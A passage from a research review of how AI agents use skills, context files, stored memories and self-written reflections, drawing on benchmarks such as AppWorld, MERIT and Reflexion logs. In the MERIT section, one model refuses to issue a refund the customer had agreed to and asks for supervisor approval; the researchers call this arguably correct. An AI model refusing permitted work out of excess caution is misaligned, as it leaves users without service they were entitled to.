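Results on new tasks are better evidence. On 417 difficult AppWorld tasks, the full library lowered GPT-5.1's success rate from 52.5% to 49.9%. After Wang and colleagues reorganised the library and hid the skills they predicted would hurt on each task, the success rate rose to 66.4%. Part of that gain came from five hand-written templates they added. In their breakdown of results on 168 other tasks, the templates added about 6 points, the reorganisation 2 and hiding skills 7.5.

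The method hid only five or six skills per task on average, so a shorter prompt is unlikely to be the main reason. To check, the researchers hid the skills with the best predicted effects instead, and success fell by 4.7 points. The agent's success therefore depended on which skills it read, and averaging over a whole library can obscure this.

### Steadier procedures

In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the same past runs on command-line tasks to prepare a skill and a "workflow memory", a cleaned-up record of the steps. Across 528 matched comparisons, agents succeeded 61.9% of the time with the skill, 55.9% with the workflow memory and 59.1% with neither.

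A language model then compared the runs and labelled how each skill had affected the agent's work. It labelled 65.7% of cases "procedural anchoring", meaning the skill supplied a usable order of steps, a checklist or a way to verify the result. It labelled only 4.5% "knowledge injection", meaning the skill supplied a fact about the subject that the agent lacked. These labels describe how the agent appeared to use the skill, but agents without one succeeded nearly as often, so many of the "anchored" runs would probably have succeeded anyway. Jiang and colleagues report human checks of their list of success and failure types, but not of these labels.

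The changes in how agents failed support the same explanation. Failures to set up the software environment fell from 5.3% of runs without a skill to 0.2% with one, and mistakes in the output format fell from 7.4% to 3.2%. Errors in the algorithm hardly changed, going from 8.3% to 7.4%. In 10.0% of the runs with a skill, the agent misapplied or ignored it.

The average gain of 2.8 points over no skill hides a much larger effect of content. Jiang and colleagues varied the runs from which they built each skill, from five successes to five failures. These are the success rates at the two extremes, in percent:

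| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from five successes | Skill from five failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4 | 75.5 | 51.6 |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8 | 72.5 | 45.0 |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 53.9 | 74.6 | 43.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0 | 79.2 | 47.7 |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6 | 74.3 | 41.0 |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench-Pro | 56.2 | 66.9 | 46.2 |

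In all six rows, skills built from successes helped and skills built from failures hurt, although both had the same format, so the presence of extra text can't explain the difference. Other compact hints were also less effective than skills. On 26 Terminal-Bench 2 tasks, the success rate was 79.2% with skills, 47.7% with a short plan based on the task's instructions, and 59.2% with a template that put testing first.

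The skills apparently came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so they could include commands that had already worked on them. The result is therefore closer to Reflexion's retries than to applying a lesson to a new task. The overlap also makes procedure harder to separate from knowledge. Jiang and colleagues describe skills that include a workaround for a missing software package or say where a file belongs. The labelling model might count either as procedure, but each is also information that the agent would otherwise have had to find.

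### Instructions obeyed without more success

An agent can follow a text closely and gain nothing from it. Many software projects contain a file, often named AGENTS.md, that gives coding agents an overview of the code and instructions for working on it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents with and without such files. Of the tasks, 300 came from popular Python projects, and models wrote the files for these. The other 138 came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written their own files.

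The agents followed the instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task, compared with less than 0.01 times when the file didn't. Projects whose files mention uv are presumably the ones that use it, which exaggerates the contrast. But the agents also used project-specific tools such as uv more, ran more tests and read more of the code when they had the files than when they didn't.

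Context files barely changed the agents' success rate. Model-written files lowered it by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while developers' files raised it by 2.4 points, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Model-written files raised the cost by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (a 2026 preprint) mentions an earlier study in which such files saved time and tokens, so the extra cost may depend on the setting.

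In the terms defined earlier, the agents relied on the files, but the average signed utility was near zero. The overviews didn't help them find the relevant code any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini even spent steps searching for the file and rereading it, although its text was already in the prompt. The files also include developers' instructions about which tools to use, such as uv, but success was measured by automatic tests that only check whether the code works.

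Files written by developers did significantly better than those written by models (p = 0.038). Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that a file contain only requirements an agent can't find elsewhere in the project. An overview that a model writes from the code mostly repeats what another agent could read there.

### When the text holds what the model lacks

Sha and colleagues tested the opposite case, in which only the skill contains the answer. They wrote 260 small tasks that each depend on an arbitrary convention, such as an invented checksum, and explained the convention only in a matching skill. Every model they tested solved 0% of the tasks with no skill or with an irrelevant skill of the same length. With the right skill, three models solved 98% to 100%, and claude-haiku-4.5 solved 72%.

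The second set of tasks used 18 real skills from the library that record details of particular research studies, such as a reagent's dose. Again, every model scored 0% without the right skill and between 61% and 78% with it. Models also scored 0% with the keyword search, because it never found the right skill even though the library contained it. Tasks in both sets require one answer rather than a series of actions, and the second set mostly requires finding a value in the text and copying it. The results show that models can use what a skill contains, but not how well an agent would follow it through a long task.

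Content therefore matters mainly when it supplies information that the task requires and the model lacks. A lesson from experience can do this by recording where the lamp is or which command finally installed a package. Advice to verify the results usually can't, which may be why replacing ReasoningBank's lessons with meaningless filler had so little effect. A developer could look for redundant lessons by prompting the model for advice before showing it any lessons. If the output includes the same rule as a lesson, storing that rule adds no information, though a reminder may still help a model that can state the rule but fails to apply it.

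## How often does an agent hold the right information and not act on it?

An agent with a useful note in its memory may still fail because it never saw the note, or because it read the note and did something else. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test of agents on long-running decision tasks, separates "did not know" from "knew but did not act" by comparing each agent with a reference policy that has no more information than the agent. To make this distinction for an agent with a memory, the experimenter has to establish what the prompt contained when the agent decided.

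An agent can also be right not to act on a memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts rejecting a memory as appropriate use when more reliable evidence contradicts it. Plain facts are the easiest case to judge. For example, a stored refund amount is either current or outdated.

### Facts from an earlier session

Mishra and Mishra's benchmark, MERIT, arranges sessions, or episodes, in sequences of four to six that concern the same people and records. In the refund task described earlier, the simulated customer agrees to an amount in one episode but tells the agent not to issue the refund yet. The other tasks involve IT operations, where the fact may be a safe software version to return to, and personal assistance, where it may be the place and time of a dinner. A program checks the final state of the simulated world, so an agent that recites the amount but doesn't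 issue the refund fails.

In early runs, some agents issued the refund immediately, so the later episode counted as a success without requiring memory. The researchers now count a success only if the success check changes from false to true during that episode. The leak check described earlier rules out the other shortcut, finding the amount somewhere other than in memory.

In the hardest tasks, the user revises the fact in a middle episode, and only the latest value is correct. With gpt-4.1-mini and a memory that retrieves past episodes by text embedding, the latest value was in the prompt in 55 cases, and the agent acted on it in 30. The published success rates imply 60 such tasks, of which the agent completed 30. Retrieval missed the value in only five, so at least 25 of the 30 failures occurred with the right value in the prompt. Better retrieval made little difference to how often the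 agent used a correct value in its prompt. It left 53% of these values unused with a simple keyword search and 45% with embeddings.

But the prompt often contained the old value as well, with nothing to show which was newer. In the transcripts, agents averaged the two, asked the user, or picked the old one. An agent that refunds the old amount has followed its memory, although the benchmark records the case as ignoring it. Other kinds of memory avoid this conflict. A summary that a model rewrites after every episode tends to keep only the latest value, and a fact store overwrites the old one. The table gives the percentage of hard tasks completed in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, in that order:

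| Agent model | Retrieval | Rewritten summary | Fact store |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini (mean of three runs) | 70 / 38 / 37 | 98 / 80 / 100 | 93 / 90 / 90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 70 / 45 / 60 | 100 / 90 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 90 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90 / 95 / 30 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 70 |

All three models also completed every hard task when the prompt contained the full transcripts in order, which include both values but show which came last. The 45% therefore mostly measures how often an agent fails to resolve a conflict between two records, not how often it disregards a fact. The figure is also unstable, since gpt-4.1-mini with retrieval completed between 45% and 90% of the hard customer support tasks, depending on the run.

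Agents sometimes left facts unused even when no facts conflicted. Given the full transcripts, gpt-4.1-mini completed only 60% of the customer-support tasks that needed several facts at once. It tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request and leave out the rest.

Value tracing undercounts use, so these counts of unused facts are upper bounds, and the error may be large. Mishra and Mishra report 93% agreement between the tracer and a human judge on 100 cases, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, of 0.63. Since the tracer erred in only one direction, these figures are consistent with it marking about 14 cases as unused and the human marking about 7. (They are also consistent with 93 and 86, but that many unused facts wouldn't fit the rest of the study.) The agent had therefore used about half of the facts in that sample that the tracer marked as ignored.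 The correction is probably smaller for the hard retrieval tasks, where the check of the final state also found 30 successes.

The researchers tried two newer models on the hard customer-support tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the pattern, completing 75% with retrieval and 100% with transcripts, summaries or the fact store. Claude Opus 4.8 completed only 75% even with full transcripts. It quoted the remembered amounts but declined to issue the refund because the record of the change "traces back only to my own confirmation messages". It asked for a supervisor's approval instead. Mishra and Mishra consider this arguably correct, since a customer who raises an agreed amount from one session to the next looks much like a fraudster. The model had the information and understood it, so neither retrieval nor comprehension explains the failure. This observation comes from one set of 50 episodes per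 type of memory.

### Preferences that an agent can recite

Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026), in *Know It, Act on It*, tested recall and behaviour on the same stored information. They took 1,000 preferences from 50 invented users and wrote each into a past conversation in three ways. A user with a pollen allergy might state it outright, mention sneezing in an email they want polished, or ask for tablets that won't make them drowsy on windy days among the blossoms. To test recall, the researchers asked the model directly, "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" To test behaviour, they used a separate session to ask for something like a location and packing list for a spring picnic, without mentioning the allergy. Without the conversations, the models answered fewer than 3% of the recall questions correctly.

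The picnic request has no single correct answer, so a second model, GPT-5, judges the responses. It reads the preference, the request and two responses, one from the model without memory and one from the system with memory. The response with memory passes if it appears to take the preference into account in a way the other does not, even if it doesn't mention the allergy. The judge is told which response had access to memory, but when the researchers hid this in 200 cases, only ten verdicts changed, five in each direction.

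The behaviour test compares responses with and without memory, so it measures whether memory changed the response more than whether the response was suitable. If a model suggests an indoor lunch even without memory, it fails when it makes an equally suitable suggestion with memory. The judge also seems to pass some responses by chance. With the memory system Zep, the agent recalled 2.3% of the preferences that users had mentioned only in passing but passed the behaviour test on 10.8%.

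Feng and colleagues define the utilization rate as the share of recalled preferences that the agent also acts on. The best of 16 systems, Claude 4.6 Sonnet with the whole history in its prompt, reached about two-thirds. That figure is an average across the three ways of expressing a preference. For preferences the user had stated outright, which most resemble a written lesson, Claude's rate ranged from 75% to 88% depending on the type of preference.

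When GPT-4o-mini read each user's whole history, about 30,000 tokens, it acted on only 16.3% of the preferences it recalled. With Mem0, a system that extracts short facts from conversations and retrieves the relevant ones, the rate rose to 54.6%. The model was the same, so much of the earlier failure came from how it received the information. However, the two rates cover different sets of preferences because Mem0 also changed which ones the model could recall.

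According to Feng and colleagues, agents are worst at acting on health and therapy preferences. This is true on average and for Mem0, but Claude 4.6 Sonnet acted on these two types most often, at 71% each.

The researchers then examined the 722 cases in which the Mem0 agent passed the recall test but failed the behaviour test. They first put the original conversation into the prompt. If the agent still failed, they replaced the conversation with a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy". The table shows which step, if any, produced a pass:

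| How the user expressed the preference | Cases | Passed with the conversation | Passed only with the plain statement | Failed with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 49% | 35% | 16% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11% | 70% | 19% |
| Implied by behaviour | 281 | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| All | 722 | 31% | 53% | 16% |

Feng and colleagues call these retrieval, comprehension and application failures. In nearly a third of the cases, then, an agent that could recite the preference probably didn't have it in the prompt when it needed it. A similarity search can find a stored note about allergies when the user asks about allergies but miss it when the user asks for a picnic plan, because that request doesn't resemble the note.

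"Comprehension" is a doubtful name for the largest group. It includes a third of the cases in which the user had stated the preference outright, leaving the agent little to work out. Stating the preference plainly beside the request also makes it more prominent and suggests that it matters. The agent may have understood the conversation but not seen its relevance to a picnic.

The cases in the last column come closest to an agent holding the right information and not acting on it. There are about 117 of them, out of roughly 1,800 in which the Mem0 agent had recalled the preference. If the responses that passed the first time would pass again, then with the preference stated plainly in the prompt, the agent would fail to use only 6% to 7% of the preferences it had recalled.

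### Past runs and summaries in coding

Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026), in *REM*, studied agents that fix bugs in software projects. Their benchmark has 99 tasks and a pool of 300 solved ones, and it marks which past run is related to each new task. This let the researchers give the agent the related run directly, which removed retrieval as a cause of failure. They supplied the run as a full transcript, a short summary, or a "phased document" that sets out how the earlier agent located the fault, understood it, fixed it and checked the fix.

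To estimate use, they listed the file paths and function names in the supplied text and counted how many turned up in the agent's own writing or commands. They discounted names that also came up in the matching run without memory. These are the averages per run for Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Text supplied | Names in the text | Names the agent referred to | Share | Tasks solved, of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
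| None | – | – | – | 23 |
| Unrelated summary | 8.9 | 0.3 | 3% | 23 |
| Related run, transcript | 67.7 | 18.1 | 27% | 24 |
| Related run, summary | 9.3 | 4.3 | 46% | 23 |
| Related run, phased document | 12.4 | 7.8 | 65% | 26 |

An agent could read a transcript well and still use a small share of its names, because most of a transcript records abandoned searches. The agent used more names in total from the transcript than from any other text. A matching name doesn't prove that the text caused the agent to use it, although the 3% for unrelated summaries suggests that few matches are coincidences.

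The number of solved tasks hardly differs. Three runs without memory solved 23, 26 and 25, so every result in the table is within the range of ordinary variation. But the transcript did change the agent's behavior. The average run fell from 70 turns to 50, but its cost rose by about 70%, and more of the agent's patches could not be applied to the code. Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent replaced some of its own exploration with reading about another run's, and gained nothing overall. In the terms defined earlier, this is strong evidence of reliance, with almost no average utility. The researchers didn't measure how closely the fix in a "related" run resembled the one required, so the old run may not have contained the answer.

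The paper's own system, REM, retrieves a phased document and adds a record of the old edits only after the agent fails a test, then removes that record after one turn. With REM, the agent solved 27.6% of the tasks over three runs, compared with 24.9% without memory (p = 0.22). It did slightly better with REM in every run, but the difference could still be due to chance. With the document alone, it solved 26.9%.

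The effect seemed to depend on the agent. With one run per model, the numbers of tasks solved were:

| Model | No memory | Retrieved document | Related document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 32 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47 | 39 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52 | 50 | 50 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a document that orients a weaker agent displaces the reasoning of a stronger one that would have found the fault unaided. A simpler explanation, at least in part, is that the two strongest models solved about twice as many tasks without memory as weaker models did, so they had more successes to lose. Only Opus 4.8's drop of eight tasks is large, and it could also be due to chance because it comes from a single run.

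The pattern is less clear in other results. *VibeMemBench* (2026) uses 111 coding tasks, each paired with a lesson that came from a past run and had helped a reference model. The lessons changed the success rates of five other models by 0 to 4.5 percentage points, and every confidence interval included zero. The two strongest models solved 77% and 79% of the tasks without memory and still gained 3.6 and 1.1 points with it.

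### Skills that stay unopened

A skill usually reaches an agent as a name and a description, and the agent has to open the file to read the rest. This adds a step at which useful text can be lost. Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, measured it on 84 tasks with skills tailored so closely that they sometimes amounted to a solution guide. They also collected 34,198 public skills for the agents to search. The table gives success rates in percent, with the share of runs that opened any skill in brackets where the agent had a choice:

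| Skills available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Tailored, with instructions to open all | 55.4 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Tailored, agent chooses | 51.2 (62) | 38.9 (86) | 31.6 (74) |
| Search results, tailored skills in the collection | 40.1 (44) | 33.5 (70) | 26.7 (66) |
| Search results, tailored skills removed | 38.4 (16) | 19.8 (38) | 19.7 (55) |

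Claude opened all the tailored skills in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when Liu and colleagues mixed them with irrelevant ones. Telling Qwen to open every skill raised its score by almost ten points, so it had been losing points by leaving skills closed. Kimi opened skills more often than the others and did no better when told to open them all. Each model ran in different agent software, which probably affects how often it opens a file.

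With the tailored skills removed, Claude still scored three points higher than it did with no skills at all, while Kimi and Qwen scored slightly lower. Liu and colleagues infer that stronger models are better at ignoring irrelevant skills and that weaker models are more likely to be harmed by them. The evidence for harm is weak, because the losses were 2.0 and 0.8 points over 252 runs per condition, too small to distinguish from chance. The inference about ignoring irrelevant skills is better supported, since Claude opened a skill in 16% of these runs and Qwen in 55%.

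The REM results, where the strongest models lost the most, may differ from this partly because the REM agents were told to read the document before doing anything else. Claude could leave a skill unopened if it looked unpromising, and that option may help a model ignore bad advice.

### Notes that agents write about their own work

None of these rates applies directly to lessons. An agent can't issue the right refund without knowing the amount, but it can often fix a bug without a note about an earlier one, so ignoring a lesson may not hurt its performance. Few lessons prescribe one exact action, which makes it harder to tell whether the agent followed them. The tailored skills also contained far more task-specific help than a typical reflection does.

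The ways information gets lost are more likely to carry over to lessons, because they don't depend on whether the text is a fact or a lesson. An agent that can state a lesson when asked may still not retrieve it during the task, just as the picnic request didn't bring up the allergy. A store that never deletes lessons can also hold an old rule beside its correction. Opus 4.8's caution raises another possibility, which none of these studies tested. A self-written lesson always traces back to the agent's own messages, so a model that distrusts such records might discount its lessons even when they are right.

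*Delivered, Not Used* (Xu, Li and Xu, 2026) provides more direct evidence. In its experiment, gpt-6-luna attempted 500 bug-fixing tasks four times with each of four memory setups, for 8,000 recorded runs. Three setups used notes that models had written from the agent's earlier work, and the fourth used a fixed collection of cards about other people's bug fixes.

A second model read each run and judged every item that memory had put in the prompt. An item counted as acted on if the agent used a specific detail from it that no earlier source had supplied, cited it as the reason for an action, or changed direction to follow it immediately after reading it. Advice such as "run the tests" counted only if some detail of the action pointed to the note. This rule guards against crediting a note for what the agent would have done anyway, but it will miss cases where general advice had an effect.

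On average, between 72% and 99% of the items in a memory delivery were irrelevant. The agent left between 51% and 80% of the relevant items unused, depending on the setup, meaning it didn't act on them, mention them or use them to open a fuller version. Repetition explains only part of this, because in every setup roughly half or more of the unused relevant items contained something new to the agent.

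When the agent acted on an item, the item usually helped. The judge rated 421 of 714 such items as helpful, 64 as making no difference and 16 as harmful, and left the other 213 undecided. At least 332 of the helpful items came from notes on the agent's earlier tasks, including 73 from tasks it had failed. So agents do use their own notes, but helpful use occurred in only 4% to 7% of runs.

Success rates with memory stayed within 0.4 points of the rate without it. In 71 runs, the agent solved a task that it had failed in all four runs without memory, but the judge found helpful use of a note in only six of those runs. Two sets of runs without memory differed by about as many tasks as runs with memory differed from runs without it, which suggests that most of the 71 successes were luck.

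## What happens when a stored reflection is wrong?

An agent that follows a bad note may do worse than it would with no memory, whereas one that ignores a good note only loses its benefit. A bad note can also keep the agent from ever discovering the mistake. Du gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that an API (a service that programs call) always returns errors with a certain parameter. The agent then avoids that call, so it never collects evidence against its belief.

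In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) searched the public logs of Reflexion for "memory confabulation", which they define as a false account of the task that the agent stores and keeps acting on, even though the simulator restates the correct task at every reset. The logs cover GPT-3.5-turbo on 134 ALFWorld tasks, with up to 15 trials each. The agent wrote at least one reflection for 50 of these tasks.

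### The repetition rate

Dixit and colleagues measure how often an agent writes the same note again. Their reflection repetition rate is

$$\mathrm{RRR} = \frac{\text{reflections after the first that nearly duplicate an earlier one}}{\text{all reflections} - 1}$$

Two notes count as near-duplicates if a standard text-matching program gives them a similarity of at least 0.85, where 1 means identical. Suppose an agent that has to heat an egg writes these five invented reflections:

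| Reflection | Text | Near-duplicate of an earlier one? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I searched the fridge first. I will try the countertop next. | Not counted |
| 2 | I searched the fridge first. I will try the countertop next. | Yes |
| 3 | I forgot to open the microwave before heating the egg. | No |
| 4 | I forgot to open the microwave before I heated the egg. | Yes |
| 5 | The egg was in the sink all along. | No |

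Two of the four later reflections are near-duplicates, so the rate is 0.5. Dixit and colleagues call a memory "frozen" when the rate is 0.5 or higher.

The rate measures how notes are worded and not whether they are true, so an agent that keeps rewriting a correct note gets a rate of 1. Small but important corrections can also count as repetition. For example, "The lamp is on desk 1, so next time I will go to desk 1 first" has a similarity of about 0.97 to the same sentence with desk 2 in place of desk 1.

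In the ALFWorld logs, 16 of the 50 tasks had frozen memories. These tasks took an average of 7.6 trials to solve, compared with 1.5 for the other 34. The rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of trials was 0.81, but some of that correlation is built into the measure. A longer run has more reflections that could be duplicates, and a run with only one reflection has no later ones, so its repetition rate is undefined (zero divided by zero). For the frozen tasks, the number of trials equals the number of reflections. If the same holds for the other 34, their average of 1.5 means about half or more had only one reflection.

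### A mug and a tomato

Dixit and colleagues checked whether the reflections were about the right task by taking the target object from each task's filename and searching the reflections for it. None of the 121 reflections in the 16 frozen memories mentioned its task's target object.

In one case, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 reflections refer to a tomato and a microwave. The researchers infer that the agent invented a different task after its first failure and pursued it for 14 trials in a row. Some other memories had the right destination but the wrong object.

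A frozen memory may only mean that the task is hard, so Dixit and colleagues reran all 16 tasks and wiped the memory before every trial. The agent solved two tasks on the first trial, both of which involved examining an object under a lamp. With memory, they had taken 7 and 8 trials. It did not solve any of the other 14 within the ten-trial limit. The researchers conclude that memory did harm on the two lamp tasks and that the rest were beyond the model's ability with or without it.

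### Vague feedback

Dixit and colleagues propose that agents write false accounts of their own failures because a bare pass or fail doesn't show which of many steps went wrong, so the model invents a plausible explanation. A unit test is more specific because it shows which check the program failed. They report frozen memories for 32% of ALFWorld tasks, 82% of WebShop tasks and 46% of HotpotQA questions, where the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. The figure was 17% for HumanEval problems, where the agent had test results.

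The HotpotQA figure doesn't belong in this comparison because "frozen" there means that the agent never answered the question correctly in seven trials. If 46% of the HotpotQA memories had repetition rates of 0.5 or more, the average rate would be at least 0.23, but it is 0.059.

The text seems to mislabel figures from the paper's table. It says the agent corrected a wrong answer 5.9% of the time on HotpotQA, 64% in ALFWorld and 83% in WebShop, but these are the average repetition rates. A correction rate of 83% in WebShop would also contradict Shinn and colleagues, who saw no sign of improvement there.

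The remaining domains differ in much more than their feedback. ALFWorld also gives the agent more than a pass or fail, since it shows "Nothing happens" after each failed command. Even when feedback is specific, the agent's diagnosis can be vague. On one HumanEval problem, the agent wrote nearly the same vague explanation nine times without identifying the input that broke its program.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) isolates the effect of missing information better. It gave two small vision-language models a multiple-choice question about why a robot had failed to detect an object. They chose the right cause in 42% and 39% of cases, which rose to 90% and 100% when the researchers added one sentence stating the relevant fact about the scene. When the models had to explain the failure in their own words, without that fact, they were right in 8% and 0% of cases. One blamed the robot's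 grip when something was hiding most of the object.

These models blamed the wrong thing when they lacked a fact, and could use the fact once the added sentence supplied it. That sentence nearly gives away the answer, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would find the cause in a long log that contains it. *Agent-Reflex* (2026) describes a similar problem with tools. If a tool returns a wrong result in the correct format, nothing in the agent's input contradicts the failed plan, and the agent's critique tends to restate that plan.

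### Extracting the failed actions

Dixit and colleagues' remedy is to have a program look for the agent's mistakes instead of relying on the agent to find them. The program scans the trajectory for commands that produced "Nothing happens" and for repeated identical actions. It lists them in the prompt, and the model has to explain each one before it writes a new plan. They also tried a milder version, in which the agent itself quotes the step that failed. Du describes a similar safeguard, which requires an agent to cite specific past events as evidence for each reflection.

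These are the results on the 16 tasks, with a limit of ten trials in all the new runs:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Reflections naming the right object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 2 | – | – |
| Agent quotes the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Program extracts failed actions | 3 | 134 of 156 (86%) | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini, ordinary reflections | 2 | 142 of 142 (100%) | 0.53 |

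Extraction made the notes more varied and more often about the right object, but the agent solved only one more task with it than with no memory. The prompt also restates the task and tells the model to name exact objects, which could raise the 86% figure even without the list of failures. The count of 156 reflections is also puzzling, because thirteen unsolved tasks with ten trials each, plus the failures before the three successes, allow for at most 137 if the agent writes one per failed trial.

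A reflection can be about the right task and still be useless or harmful. GPT-4o-mini named the right object every time, but its notes were repetitive and it solved no more tasks than GPT-3.5-turbo did without memory. In one task, text from its numbered plans appeared in its commands for nine trials in a row, and the simulator returned "Nothing happens" for every line.

The researchers also tried extraction on the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories. The agent solved two before and two after, though not the same two. The average repetition rate fell from 0.59 to 0.44, but only because the agent solved two problems on the first attempt and wrote no reflections, which counted as a rate of zero. On the other two, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

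### Do the notes belong to these tasks?

The paper's main table lists how many trials each of the 16 tasks took in the original logs. Twelve took ten or fewer, but the table's summary row lists zero tasks solved by the original agent. If the individual entries are right, the agent solved ten of the tasks within ten trials only when it had memory, so memory helped on far more tasks than it harmed.

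A mismatch between the logs and the task files could explain this. The paper identifies tasks by labels such as "env_22". Reflexion builds on an agent design called ReAct, and the ReAct code published in *ReAct Prompting* (Yao, 2023) runs the ALFWorld tasks in whatever order the simulator supplies them. If Reflexion's labels record only a task's place in that order, the logs and files must follow the same order to be matched correctly. Otherwise, notes from a task about heating a tomato could be matched with the file for a task about cooling a mug.

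The agent would then have understood its task. This would also explain how it solved tasks when all its notes were about a different object. In another of the 16 tasks, Dixit and colleagues describe an agent that followed a search route from "a previous environment layout". A Reflexion agent's notes come from attempts at a single task, so this would be strange unless the log came from another room.

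Finding no matches would not be surprising either. If the logs and files were paired at random, and each pair had a 10% chance of sharing an object, there would be a 19% chance of no match among 16 tasks ($0.9^{16}$).

This evidence doesn't prove that the logs are mismatched, but the researchers could easily check. The simulator prints the task at the start of each trial, and their extraction program already reads that line. They could compare it with the file name for every old log, or count how often the notes for the other 34 tasks name the right object. The paper reports neither check. It also gives no count of right objects for new GPT-3.5-turbo runs with ordinary reflections, so the rise from 0% to 86% is a comparison between old logs and new runs.

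The two cases of harm are also uncertain. A Reflexion agent's memory is empty on its first attempt. If "one trial" means that the new agent succeeded on its first attempt, the lack of memory can't explain its success, because the original agent also had no notes on its first attempt and failed. The paper sometimes counts trials from zero, so the new agent may have failed once and then succeeded. Bad notes could then explain why the original agent kept failing. But a task that goes unusually badly in one run will tend to go better in another. Both tasks also took only one or two trials in every other new condition, including GPT-4o-mini with ordinary reflections.

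These doubts don't affect the finding about repetition, which comes from comparing reflections only with one another. In 16 of 50 tasks, the agent kept writing nearly the same reflection while it kept failing. The new runs also show that naming the right object isn't enough to solve a task. The claim that agents replaced their task with another one depends on the check against the logs, and at most two tasks support the claim that false reflections caused failures.

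### How well newer models diagnose failed runs

*R³L* (2026) contradicts the pessimistic view of ALFWorld, stating that failures there usually come from single wrong actions that are easy to diagnose and fix. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results when they tested this directly in *BenchTrace*. They collected 1,821 records of agents' attempts in six environments, including ALFWorld, and labelled the main mistakes. They then asked GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B whether a run contained a failure, which steps it occurred in and what caused it.

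Both models got all three answers right for fewer than 30% of the runs. They nearly always recognised that something had gone wrong, but that was easy because the researchers had selected runs with failures. A model's answer counted as finding the right steps if it overlapped the labelled range by at least 60%, measured as the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in at least one. For example, an answer of steps 10 to 14 fails when the labelled range is 12 to 16, because the overlap is only 3/7, or 43%.

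When the researchers supplied the correct steps, a judge model gave GPT-4.1's explanations an average score of 0.75 out of 1 and Qwen3-32B's 0.60. In ALFWorld, the scores were 0.79 and 0.66. The labels are uncertain because the two models that drafted them often disagreed about the type of mistake before a human expert resolved the conflicts.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether a correct diagnosis helps. They gave agents a past run containing a failure, then started them in another run just before the same type of failure occurred. Agents avoided the new failure 48.5% of the time when the model had diagnosed the past one correctly, compared with 37.3% otherwise. The published figures imply that agents avoided it only about 21% of the time when the model had found the right steps but misjudged the cause. This is consistent with wrong diagnoses misleading agents, but the groups contain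 different mixes of tasks, and failures that are easy to diagnose may also be easy to avoid.

In ALFWorld, Reflexion barely changed how often either model avoided the failure. Qwen3-32B avoided it 16.1% of the time with Reflexion and 15.4% without any memory, while GPT-4.1 avoided it 16.5% of the time with Reflexion and 18.5% without.

Models from late 2026 are better at finding mistakes in failed runs but still miss many. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 126 failed runs by teams of agents and asked which step had caused each failure. GPT-5.5 picked the same step as the human label in 45% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 in 45% to 50%, compared with 12% for random guesses. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, so the models may not have seen all the evidence.

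Other tools can help find the step where a run failed. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8% of runs by automatically generated teams and 18.9% of runs by hand-built ones. A method that traces how the steps depend on one another raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. *AgentRx* (2026) comes closer to Dixit and colleagues' remedy. It checks each step against rules derived from the task's policy and tools, then gives the violations to a model that decides where the run failed and why. On 170 failed runs, it was better than earlier methods at finding the step and better than a model judging alone at naming the type of cause.

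Diagnosis can be much more accurate in a narrow setting. In *F4R* (2026), GPT-5.5 used a skill written for analysing videos of robot failures. It correctly named both the first stage that failed and the cause in 69 of 80 runs, and in five more on a second attempt. The runs covered only eight tabletop tasks. The failures it never explained involved small camera shifts or lighting changes.

In most of these studies, a model is asked about runs by other agents, whereas a Reflexion agent has to explain its own. It may still believe its own mistake, but it may also find its own reasoning easier to follow. *SRPO* (2026) examines reflections that a model wrote about its own answers to competition mathematics problems. GPT-4 rated 67% of 500 reflections as clearly helpful. Among those that didn't work, 42% gave correct but generic advice, 35% misidentified the cause, and 23% concerned problems beyond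 the model's ability. If this holds for agents too, many unhelpful reflections are generic rather than false.

### Failures the agent doesn't notice

A Reflexion agent at least learns that it has failed. Coding agents often have to judge that for themselves, and they can't reflect on a mistake they don't notice. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents build software features in stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. Hidden tests checked every stage, but the agents never saw the results.

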